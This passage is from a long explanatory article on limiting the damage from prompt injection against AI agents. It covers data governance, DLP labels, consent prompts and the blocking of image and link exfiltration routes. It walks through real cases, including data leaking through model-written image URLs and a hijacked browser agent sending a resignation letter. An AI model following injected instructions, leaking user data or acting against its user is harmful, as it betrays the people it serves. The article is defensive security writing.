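# Limiting the damage from prompt injection: data governance, user consent and the blocking of known exfiltration routes

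## What an injected instruction can do, and what limiting the damage means

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves this text in an email, a file, a web page or another program's output, and the model reads it later while working for somebody else. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, put prompt injection at the top of its 2025 list for applications that use language models.

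Developers train models to ignore such text and build filters to catch it, but neither works every time. A second line of defence therefore assumes that an injection has succeeded and tries to limit the damage. Three such controls are widely used. Data governance restricts what the software can read, fixed rules block known ways of sending data out, and consent prompts let the user approve or refuse a risky action before it goes ahead. Microsoft described the three together in July 2025, in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*.

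### How a model comes to follow a stranger's instructions

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of observing the environment, deciding what to do next, and doing it. The tools are ordinary software for tasks such as searching a mailbox, fetching a web page, or running commands on a computer. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. An agent that goes wrong may already have sent an email before the user notices, whereas a plain chatbot would only have given a bad answer.

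The problem starts when the program adds the fetched email to the model's input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the email deserve very different degrees of trust, but the program joins them into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works on), and the same layers of the network process all of it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and train the model to give less weight to the text between the marks. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves tokens, and respecting them is learned behavior that no other part of the software enforces.

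Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, but it is harder to fix. A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database engine can never run the text. This works because a database engine handles commands and data differently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone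 can fully fix the problem in a language model.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in outside text. A programmer may ask it to install a package according to the documentation, or an office worker may ask it to go through the to-do list in a shared file. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) explains that blocking all outside instructions stops this legitimate work, while allowing them lets attacks through. The presence of an instruction in a document therefore does not by itself make it an attack, and an injected instruction succeeds only when the model follows it in place of the user's task.

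### A mailbox of 5,000 messages

In a hypothetical case, a user's assistant is an agent with access to a mailbox of 5,000 messages, 200 of which are confidential (contracts, salary letters and a few medical results). The user asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail. One of the unread messages, from a sender the user has never met, contains a prompt injection.

The user doesn't have to do anything careless, or even open the message. When the assistant fetches the unread mail, the surrounding program adds the text of every message to the model's input, which then contains both the user's request for a summary and the stranger's request for something else. If the model follows the stranger's request, it acts with the user's permissions. It can therefore search all 5,000 messages the user has access to, although the task required only a handful of unread ones.

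Much the same thing was possible in a real product, the email assistant Superhuman AI. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes the case in a January 2026 entry in his public log of such attacks, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, an injection in one untrusted message could make it submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's form. The software restricted which web domains it could load images from, but the permitted domains included one where anyone can set up a form that collects data. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and issued a fix.

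### Two kinds of harm, and what theft requires

Microsoft sorts the consequences of a successful injection into exfiltration and unintended actions.

Exfiltration is the transfer of a user's private data to someone not entitled to it. The agent has to find the data, and then it needs an exfiltration route, which is any mechanism by which data it holds can reach an outsider. Microsoft's list of routes includes images that the user's browser loads from an attacker's server, links that the user clicks, tools that write to public places, and covert channels. In a covert channel, an outsider observes a side effect of a tool and learns a single bit from whether the agent used it. The browser loads images without a click, so data can leak through an image as soon as the answer appears on the screen.

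An unintended action is anything the agent does in the user's name that the user did not want. It might send colleagues a link to a fraudulent page, in a message that passes every check for forged senders because it comes from the user's account. It might run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's tests on its own browser agent. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for injections found one that worked through a planted email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

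No secret left the company in that test, so a rule against sending private data to outsiders would not have stopped the letter. Exfiltration threatens almost any agent that holds private data, while the risk of unintended actions depends on which tools the agent has. If the assistant in the invented mailbox can only read and summarise, it cannot resign on anyone's behalf, but it can still leak data if the window that displays its summary loads images from the web.

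Either harm can go unnoticed, since most users look only at the final answer. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition that tested this. To score, an attacker generally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and keep every sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. They had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack, such as being able to see the conversation up to that point, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Even so, the user of the invented mailbox could receive an accurate summary of the morning's mail and have no reason to suspect anything.

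For exfiltration there is a simple test of whether an agent is exposed at all. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that have to hold together:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- The agent can communicate with the outside in some way that could carry the data.

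The mailbox assistant meets the condition on private data because it can read 5,000 private messages. It takes in untrusted content because anybody who knows the address can write to it. A tool for sending mail or a window that loads images would meet the remaining condition by giving the data a way out. In Willison's own example, a single tool met all three conditions. It was a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and it could read public comments that anyone may post, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. More often, users create the combination themselves by plugging in tools from different suppliers, and no single supplier can prevent it.

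Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but access to private data and exposure to untrusted content are hard to remove from an email assistant. An assistant that cannot read the mail cannot summarise it, and the mailbox contains both the private data and the untrusted content. Willison concludes that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, though he also warns that such routes are almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can provide one.

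The test treats access to private data as a yes-or-no matter, so an assistant that can reach 4,800 messages but not the 200 confidential ones still meets the condition, even though a theft would do much less harm. The test also covers only theft, so it misses the resignation letter, which required only an untrusted email and a tool for sending mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies two terms from older security engineering to agents, and together they cover both kinds of harm. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

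### Prevention, detection and limiting the impact

Microsoft groups its defences by when they act. Prevention aims to keep the model from following injected text. It includes carefully written standing instructions from the developer and Spotlighting, a technique that transforms outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's words. Detection looks for injections as they arrive. Microsoft's tool for this, Prompt Shields, is a classifier, a model trained on known attacks to sort suspicious text from harmless text. Limiting the impact applies once both have failed and the model is following the attacker's instructions.

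Controls at any of these stages can be probabilistic or deterministic. A probabilistic control, such as Spotlighting or Prompt Shields, makes an attack less likely to succeed but can fail on any given attempt. A deterministic control is a rule enforced by ordinary software, which applies the same way whatever an injected instruction makes the model do. For example, the program that sends mail for the invented assistant could reject every address outside the user's company. No wording in an email could get around that rule, because the program checks only the address.

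Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where possible because they offer "hard guarantees". It also concedes that deterministic detection of injections is still an open research problem, which helps to explain why so many of the hard rules instead limit what the agent can reach and do. These guarantees are narrow, since a rule about mail addresses does not prevent a leak through a link in the summary. A rule can also work as intended and still allow a leak if it trusts the wrong domain, as happened at Superhuman.

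For the overall approach Microsoft draws a parallel with exploit mitigations in ordinary software. Programs written in languages such as C often contain memory bugs, which let an attacker overwrite parts of the computer's memory that ought to be off limits. Decades of effort have not found them all. So engineers added measures that make a bug hard to exploit even while it is still there:

- A stack canary is a secret value stored next to the address to which a function will return. The program checks the value before returning and shuts down if it has changed.
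- Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to aim.
- Data execution prevention (DEP) marks areas of memory as data, and the processor refuses to run anything stored there as code.

None of these repairs the bug. The parallel in attitude is fair, but it is limited, because DEP relies on the processor to enforce a line between data and instructions, and a language model has no such line. With an agent, the enforcement has to happen outside the model, in the software around its tools. The history of exploit mitigations is also a warning, since attackers got past DEP by stringing together pieces of code that were already in memory and allowed to run.

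Microsoft therefore uses three controls. The first is data governance. An injection is powerful because the agent has the same access as the user, and finer permissions can reduce that access. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office documents and mail, administrators can do this with labels that mark files as sensitive. The second control is blocking known exfiltration routes. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route with a fixed rule and then looked for similar routes, including certain untrusted links. The third is the user's explicit consent, which Microsoft relies on for risks that the first two controls don't address. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

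Consent fits awkwardly into the scheme because software can guarantee that the user is asked and that nothing happens until they answer, but not that they answer well. Microsoft acknowledges that asking for consent worsens the user's experience, but calls the pattern potentially "very effective". Microsoft is describing its own design, and it gives no figures on how often any of the three controls has stopped an attack.

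In the invented mailbox, labels could keep the assistant from accessing the 200 confidential messages. A blocking rule could stop the summary window from contacting outside servers. A consent prompt could hold any outgoing message until the user had looked at it. Each of these measures would act after the model had started following the attacker's instructions.

### Why designers assume that the injection succeeds

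Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for organisations that build such systems, lists "Assume indirect prompt injection will happen" as its first practice. The reasoning behind this advice, which can sound defeatist, has five premises.

1. A useful agent has to read text that strangers can write. For a mail assistant this is the whole job.
2. Current models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
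3. Training and filters reduce the rate at which injections succeed, but do not bring it to zero. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, every one of the 13 models gave way at least some of the time.
4. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.
5. The damage from a success depends on what the surrounding software permits, and developers can restrict that with rules that the model has no power to change.

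People tend to misjudge the fourth premise because a defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds excellent. Willison calls the 95% catch rate that some products advertise "very much a failing grade" in web security. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance, and three hundred give 95%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will probably resist close copies of it, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. The same message sent to 10,000 mailboxes at a 1% success rate would compromise about 100 of them.

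If all five premises hold, the sensible course is to design the system so that an attacker who captures the model gains little. David C suggests measuring the exposure by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. If this rule were applied strictly to the mailbox, the assistant would lose access to every other message while it read the stranger's. That would be very safe, but it would rule out most of what people want from an assistant that works across a whole inbox.

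OpenAI reaches the same conclusion through a comparison with human staff. A customer service worker who can issue refunds will eventually meet a convincing liar. Because the worker may not spot every lie, firms also use a computer system to cap refunds, which limits how much of the company's money a deceived employee can lose.

The second premise describes present models, and it is the one that future research could overturn. David C writes only that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. OpenAI has called a full solution unlikely, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise denies that the problem can be solved once and then left alone. These are informed expectations from people who defend such systems for a living, not proofs.

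The fifth premise causes more difficulty in practice. An agent restricted enough to be harmless may no longer be useful, and OpenAI has acknowledged that deterministic guarantees against prompt injection are hard to obtain. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. Prevention still helps, because the fewer injections succeed, the less often the system has to rely on the rules that limit the damage.

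### Whether better models make this unnecessary

These measures cost money and make systems less convenient to use, and there is a reasonable argument that they will soon be unnecessary. Models have become much harder to fool. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in none of 129 browser test scenarios. If a model resists every injection, nobody needs labels, blocked links or interruptions.

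The zero rate, however, was for the model combined with two layers of protective software, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without those layers the rate was 3.7%, so the result supports limiting what an agent can do at least as much as it supports relying on the model. Even if the 129 scenarios were independent random draws, a perfect score would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers do not draw at random. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), stronger automated attacks still succeeded against the most robust models tested, some months after the success rate of attacks written by people had fallen below 1% on the best of them. Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals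 are developing injection tools of their own.

People also give more capable agents more accounts, more tools and longer stretches of unsupervised work, so each injection that succeeds can do more damage. The objection is strongest when an assistant has little access. It is reasonable to rely on the model alone if the assistant reads only public web pages, holds no private data and cannot send or buy anything, but not if it can read the 200 confidential messages.

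## Data governance: restricting what the agent can reach

Data governance relies on the fact that an agent cannot leak a message it could not read. The software that fetches the data enforces access restrictions before any text reaches the model. If a hijacked assistant requests a restricted salary letter, the mail server will refuse, however many times the assistant repeats the request.

The guarantee holds only if the check covers every way text can reach the model, including any memory the agent keeps of earlier conversations. The check also protects whole documents rather than the facts in them, so if a colleague's reply quotes the salary, the agent can still read the figure there even when the original letter is blocked.

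### An assistant with all its user's permissions

The principle of least privilege, an old rule of security engineering, is that each program should get only the permissions its task requires. Office assistants often break this rule. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it, so it can retrieve anything that person is allowed to open. In the invented mailbox, it could retrieve all 5,000 messages to write a summary that needs perhaps a dozen.

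Inherited permissions stop an employee from using the assistant to read a colleague's mail, but they don't help against an injection, which uses the victim's own permissions. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) points out that a successful attack on an executive could therefore have serious consequences for the whole organisation.

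People also tend to have wider permissions than anyone intended. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can open a library of board papers because somebody gave a project group access three years earlier. The analyst may never have looked there, but Copilot searches everything the analyst can open, so it answers a question about the latest quarter with a summary of the board papers.

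An administrator can restrict access for both the person and the agent, or for the agent alone. In SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, a restricted access policy limits a site to one group of users. The policy blocks anyone outside the group, even people who had earlier permissions or a shared link. A separate feature, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site from Copilot without changing people's own access.

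Rights to read and rights to act need separate settings, because stealing data requires both. If an assistant can send mail but can read only the message it is answering, an attacker can steal little through it, though it could still send something as damaging as the resignation letter in OpenAI's test. If a single sign-in grants both kinds of right, an injection in any message can use them together. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (Information security and compliance, 2026) recommends treating agents like employees, each with its own identity and only the rights its job requires.

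### From a label to a blocked answer

Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for classifying and protecting an organisation's data. With Copilot, it works through sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP) policies.

A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or message that states how confidential it is. Any protection attached to the label stays with the content when the file moves. A typical company might have labels such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Highly Confidential. A user can choose a label, an administrator can set a default for a document library, or software can scan existing files and label them. Microsoft's automatic labelling handles up to 500,000 files a day in SharePoint and OneDrive (its storage for personal work files), so a company with 20 million unlabelled files would need at least 40 days to label them all.

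To keep Copilot from processing files with a particular label, an administrator has to write a DLP policy, which blocks the processing or sending of data that matches a label or pattern. The administrator applies the policy to Copilot, sets the label as the condition, and chooses the action that prevents Copilot from processing matching items. Bertram warns administrators not to rely on the label's name, since a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" without any rule that restricts Copilot. A change to the policy can take up to four hours to reach users.

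Suppose an employee then asks Copilot a question whose best source is a labelled contract. Copilot finds the contract using the employee's permissions. According to Microsoft, it checks the DLP policy before retrieving the content of a file the user refers to. It leaves the contract's text out of the answer and tells the employee that organisational policy excluded some content. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that administrators can now add their own link to this notice. If the employee has the contract open in Word, Copilot's features there switch off.

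The employee can still open the contract, because a DLP rule does not change anyone's permissions. The rule moves Copilot closer to least privilege by giving it less access than its user has.

Copilot may still list the excluded contract among its citations, so the employee knows where to look. However, such citations might also expose a document's existence and title to an injected agent. A title such as "Notice of dismissal", followed by a name, reveals most of what the document contains.

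### Encryption and the right to copy

A label can also encrypt the content and attach usage rights that determine what each authorised reader may do. In Microsoft's system, VIEW lets a person open a document and EXTRACT lets them copy text out of it. Copilot can summarise the document only for a reader who has both rights. If the reader has only VIEW, Copilot can still supply a link.

According to Bertram, encrypting a document without granting the EXTRACT right blocks summaries even in applications that a DLP rule doesn't cover. It also prevents people from copying text, which can be a nuisance when a team is working on the document. In Microsoft's Edge browser, however, Copilot can use encrypted content in the active tab without the EXTRACT right unless the organisation has set up DLP there.

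An administrator who encrypts content with the default settings may wrongly assume that Copilot can't reach it. When an administrator adds encryption to a label, Microsoft's default permission level is Editor, which includes EXTRACT. Outlook's "Encrypt-Only" option also includes EXTRACT, but "Do Not Forward" does not.

The person who encrypts a document always keeps every right over it, including EXTRACT. If the user of the invented mailbox encrypts and sends a salary letter, the recipient's assistant may be unable to summarise it, but the user's own assistant still can. A personnel manager who writes such letters all day would therefore get little protection from usage rights and would need the DLP rule as well. For its most sensitive files, a company can use Double Key Encryption, in which it holds one of the two keys and Copilot cannot read the files.

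### Rules on what the user types

Two other DLP rules check the user's prompt for sensitive information types, which are patterns such as card and passport numbers, or terms the organisation defines, such as the code name of a merger. One rule stops Copilot from answering a prompt that contains a match. The other, described in Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026), lets Copilot answer from the organisation's own data but stops it from searching the web, so the sensitive text does not go to an outside search service.

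These rules help when an employee pastes a customer's card number into a question. They do much less against an injection because, according to Microsoft's documentation, they check the text that the user enters directly. A prompt such as "Summarise my unread mail" contains no card number, and the injected instruction and the private data arrive later, in the messages that Copilot fetches. Nothing in the documentation indicates that the rules would check a search query the model composed from those messages. The query would at least go to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and not straight to the attacker.

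### What the rules cover in December 2026

Microsoft announced the rule for labelled content in November 2024 and has since extended it in stages. By early December 2026 these parts were generally available:

- The rule covers labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored. Copilot used to look up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, so the rule missed a file on a laptop. Office programs now report the label themselves, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) explains. Microsoft (2026) marked the change as launched by mid-July.
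- It covers labelled email, but only messages sent on or after 1 January 2025. It does not cover calendar invitations.
- The rule that blocks sensitive prompts entered general availability in April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) listed the web-search rule as launched by mid-June.
- The same policies now apply to Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for long tasks that run across several applications. Microsoft (2026) planned general availability there for October, and Information security and compliance listed Cowork as covered in early November.

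These controls do not work until an administrator turns them on. Microsoft supplies a default policy for sensitive prompts but ships it in simulation mode, which logs matches without blocking the prompts. Bertram adds that the rule for labelled content requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licences, so some organisations that pay for Copilot cannot use the rule.

Several gaps remain even with the rules switched on. Copilot doesn't recognise labels applied by another organisation or labels on Teams chats. A label on a Teams workspace doesn't apply to the messages inside it. The rules also don't cover files that a user uploads into a prompt. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026) reported on 1 December that Microsoft had announced scanning for uploads, and that most of the new features were due to enter preview in January 2027.

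Channel Agent is a separate assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel. A DLP rule cannot stop it from summarising labelled files. It checks the usage rights of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so it can show people the content of documents they have no permission to open, even without an attack. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

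The rules govern what Copilot reads, but not everything it does afterwards. In June 2026 a customer asked about Copilot opening a stored file and uploading it to an outside service while operating a browser by itself. The reply on Microsoft's site was that the documentation provided did not describe any control over that upload. A label rule could stop Copilot from using the file's content as a source, but preventing the upload requires a separate limit on the browser.

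### Counting what stays exposed

Suppose the hypothetical user's company has turned on the DLP rule, all the mail in the mailbox dates from 2025 or later, and the software works as intended. The number of messages a prompt-injected assistant could read then depends on how many of the 200 confidential messages have the company's label.

| Confidential messages with a label | Messages the assistant can read | Confidential messages among them |
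|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5,000 | 200 |
| All 200 | 4,800 | 0 |
| 150 (a quarter unlabelled) | 4,850 | 50 |

If no messages are labelled, the rule matches nothing and the company is no safer than before. Full labelling brings the last column to zero, but the agent can still read 4,800 messages. Some of these may be more sensitive than their lack of a label suggests, since a routine message might contain a password reset link or the dates when a house will be empty.

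Labelling three-quarters of the confidential mail can protect much less than three-quarters of the information in it, because the same information often appears in several messages. Suppose that five of the 200 messages contain the terms of one contract, and that the missing labels fall at random. An attacker who wants the terms needs only one message that the assistant can read. The chance that all five are labelled is about 23%, so in the other 77% of cases the assistant can read at least one.

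Labels are unlikely to be missing at random. The contracts and medical results in the mailbox may well have come from outside the company, and Copilot ignores labels that a law firm or hospital applied under its own system. The rule also does not cover mail sent before 2025. If 40 of the 150 labelled messages were that old, the number of exposed confidential messages would rise from 50 to 90.

Microsoft plans to reduce this dependence on labels. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a rule, due in January 2027, that would keep files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified their content as sensitive. The rule could catch some of the 50 unlabelled messages, but only those Purview had recognised as sensitive. Purview could miss a confidential negotiation, which may have no distinctive pattern like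 the fixed format of a card number.

### Keeping outside mail away from the agent

Another DLP rule restricts the untrusted content instead of the private data. It prevents Copilot from using email from outside the organisation, so the stranger's message would stay in the inbox but Copilot would never read it. The rule has been in preview since June 2026 and is off by default. General availability is scheduled for January and February 2027, according to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026).

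*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) explains that the rule compares the sender's domain with a list of the organisation's own domains and does not inspect the message. This makes the control deterministic, but an injection sent from a colleague's hijacked account would count as internal, and a stranger's message forwarded by a colleague presumably would too. The rule also does not block injections in shared documents or web pages.

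The rule would also make the assistant less useful, because it could no longer summarise anything from a customer, a supplier or a law firm. The rule applies to old messages as well as new ones. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to the accounts attackers are most likely to target, such as those of executives. But many executives would presumably miss summaries of their outside mail more than most people would.

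### When the rule failed: fault CW1226324

In early 2026 Copilot Chat began summarising some emails labelled confidential, although customers' DLP policies excluded them. Customers started reporting the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft published advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

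Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* reported that the company had not confirmed how many customers the fault affected. In its brief explanation, Microsoft also did not say whether the error had always been there or came from a later change.

The protection depended on the exclusion applying in every folder Copilot could search, and that assumption failed without anyone tricking the model. A deterministic control is software, so its guarantee lasts only as long as the software works. If 60 of the 200 labelled messages in the invented mailbox had been in Sent Items, Copilot would have been able to read all 60 again, and the administrator's settings would have looked unchanged.

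Customers can check for this kind of failure themselves. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes a test in which the writer sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Because the fix had already arrived, Copilot acknowledged that a message existed but withheld its content. Confidential mail ends up in Sent Items whenever somebody sends it, so the writer reasonably asks why Microsoft's own testing had not covered such an obvious folder.

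Microsoft responded that the fault had not given anyone access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) quotes the statement from the news site BleepingComputer. The statement fairly addresses one concern, since Copilot showed the summaries to people who could already open the messages and no employee gained access to a colleague's mailbox. None of these accounts reports an attack that used the fault.

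Microsoft's reply does not rule out the injection risk, however. The DLP rule is meant to keep Copilot from processing messages that its user is authorised to see, so its failure normally affects only those messages. By Microsoft's standard, the rule could stop working altogether without anyone seeing anything improper. An injected agent acts with the user's authority, so once Copilot could read the labelled messages in Sent Items, an attacker who hijacked it would have passed every permission check and needed only an exfiltration route to obtain them.

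The same reasoning applies to drafts. They could be more valuable to an attacker than sent messages, because nobody else has seen them. An unsent offer for another company, for example, is worth more to an outsider than one the other side has already received. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros mentions the opposing argument, that exposing drafts matters less because they are personal to the user and nobody else has received them.

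### The data a task needs

Even when the software works perfectly, labels sort messages by how confidential they are, not by whether the task needs them. With all 200 confidential messages labelled, the assistant can still read the other 4,800 to summarise a dozen. A stricter design would have the surrounding program fetch the dozen unread messages and give the model no way to search for others. This would cut the number of messages an injection could reach by a factor of 400.

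The stricter design works for a summary of unread mail because the program can determine in advance which messages the task involves. It fails when the user asks for "the contract that Anna mentioned last spring", because finding the contract requires searching the mailbox. A system could ask the user before widening the search, or attach labels that follow the data through each step of the agent's work, but the agent would still have to read the contract to answer.

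If one of the unread messages is a confidential salary letter with a label, Copilot's rule leaves it out of the summary and the user has to open it. If the company relaxes the rule so that the assistant can summarise salary letters, a hijacked assistant can read them too. No setting can both let the model read the letter for the user and guarantee that a hijacked model hasn't read it. The stranger's email is in the same batch of unread mail, so the model may already have the other eleven messages in its context when it reads the injected instruction.

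## Blocking images and links that carry data out

An attacker who has placed an instruction in the same context as private messages still needs a way to get the messages out. In a chat window, the simplest way is to have the model include an image in its answer, with the private data in the image's URL. The user's browser sends the data when it requests the image, so the model needs no email tool or network access.

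### Why showing a picture sends a request

A web page usually contains only the addresses of its images, and the browser requests each image from the server named in its address. Assistants such as Copilot write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The program around the model converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, so if an answer contains an image, the browser requests it at once.

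The first part of a web address identifies a server, and the rest specifies what the server should return. An attacker who runs the server can accept any text in the second part, so an injected instruction can make the model put private data into the address of an image on that server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. The attacker then only has to read the log to get the data.

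The user may see nothing unusual. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes an early version of the attack, by Roman Samoilenko, that used a single-pixel image. An address can run to thousands of characters, and an answer can contain many images. If each address carried 2,000 characters, three images would be enough to send out a 6,000-character contract from the invented mailbox.

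A clickable link can carry the same data, but the browser sends it only when the user clicks. The attacker needs only that click, and few people would think to inspect the address first when the link appears in an answer from their own assistant, with visible text written by the model.

### Where software can stop the request

The program that displays the model's answer can block all images. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a trackr.live commentary for security teams, reports that Google did this as an immediate fix for AI Studio, its site for developers, by showing image markup as plain text. A milder version shows images only from trusted domains. GitHub chose this for its programming assistant in June 2024, as Willison notes in *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

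Links need their own filter. The program can delete an outside link or turn it into text that the user cannot click. Microsoft 365 Copilot removes links to outside sites before the user sees the answer. Agentforce Coworker, an assistant from the business software company Salesforce, hides web addresses unless an administrator has added them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*.

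Such filters search the text of the answer, so they fail if the model writes an image or a link in a form they do not recognise. A content security policy acts later, in the browser. It is a set of rules that the server sends with the page, and one of them lists the domains from which the page may load images. The browser checks each image's domain against this list and does not request the image if the domain is missing. The browser has already worked out the image's address by then, so the check works however the model wrote the image.

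The rule holds even if an attacker controls every word the model writes, because the server sends the policy separately and the model cannot edit it. If the policy for the invented assistant's summary window allowed images only from the company's picture server, a request to the stranger's server would never leave the user's computer.

This guarantee covers only the browser's requests for images. The image list does not apply when a user clicks a link, because a click opens a new page. It also does not apply to requests that the assistant's servers make, or to a phone app that displays answers without a browser. The policy also has no effect on what a listed domain does with the data it receives.

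### The first fixes, in 2023

Johann Rehberger reported the image route to Microsoft on 8 April 2023 and to OpenAI a day later. *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration against the chat assistant in Microsoft's search engine. Text on a web page, which could have been a reader's comment or an advertisement, took over the conversation. A couple of exchanges later, the assistant displayed an image whose address contained a summary of the conversation and a secret from the page, and loading the image sent both to Rehberger's server.

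Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had applied a fix, and his earlier tests no longer worked. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written almost three years after the report, he dates the fix to May 2023, so it may have been in place some weeks before Microsoft told him. He could observe one part of the fix from outside, a content security policy that allowed images from four Bing domains.

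Anthropic took two weeks to fix the same flaw in its assistant, Claude, in July 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Claude stopped loading images automatically and displayed a "Show Image" button instead. An image then posed roughly the same risk as a link, because data could leave only if the user clicked.

Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* records that OpenAI at first declined to fix the problem. In December 2023, OpenAI changed the ChatGPT website to check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before showing the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* calls this a step in the right direction but lists several weaknesses. OpenAI did not disclose how the server decided which addresses were safe. In a quick test,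 9 of 36 very similar addresses on Rehberger's own site passed, which was enough to leak small amounts of data. The iPhone app lacked the check because OpenAI had built it into the website's code and would have to add it to each app separately. OpenAI has since published a stricter rule that checks the exact address.

The flaw kept appearing in new products, and Rehberger counts dozens of cases across the industry since his first reports. Even within Microsoft, the fix for Bing Chat did not cover a site where developers try out models. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a separate fix there. By July 2025 the company had a broader policy. It wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for ways to protect against "the general class of issues, including variants".

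For images, that policy depends on every listed domain being harmless, and there was early evidence that this doesn't always hold. When Rehberger tested Google's assistant Bard in 2023, its content security policy blocked his image. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how he then got around the policy.

### A listed service that forwards requests

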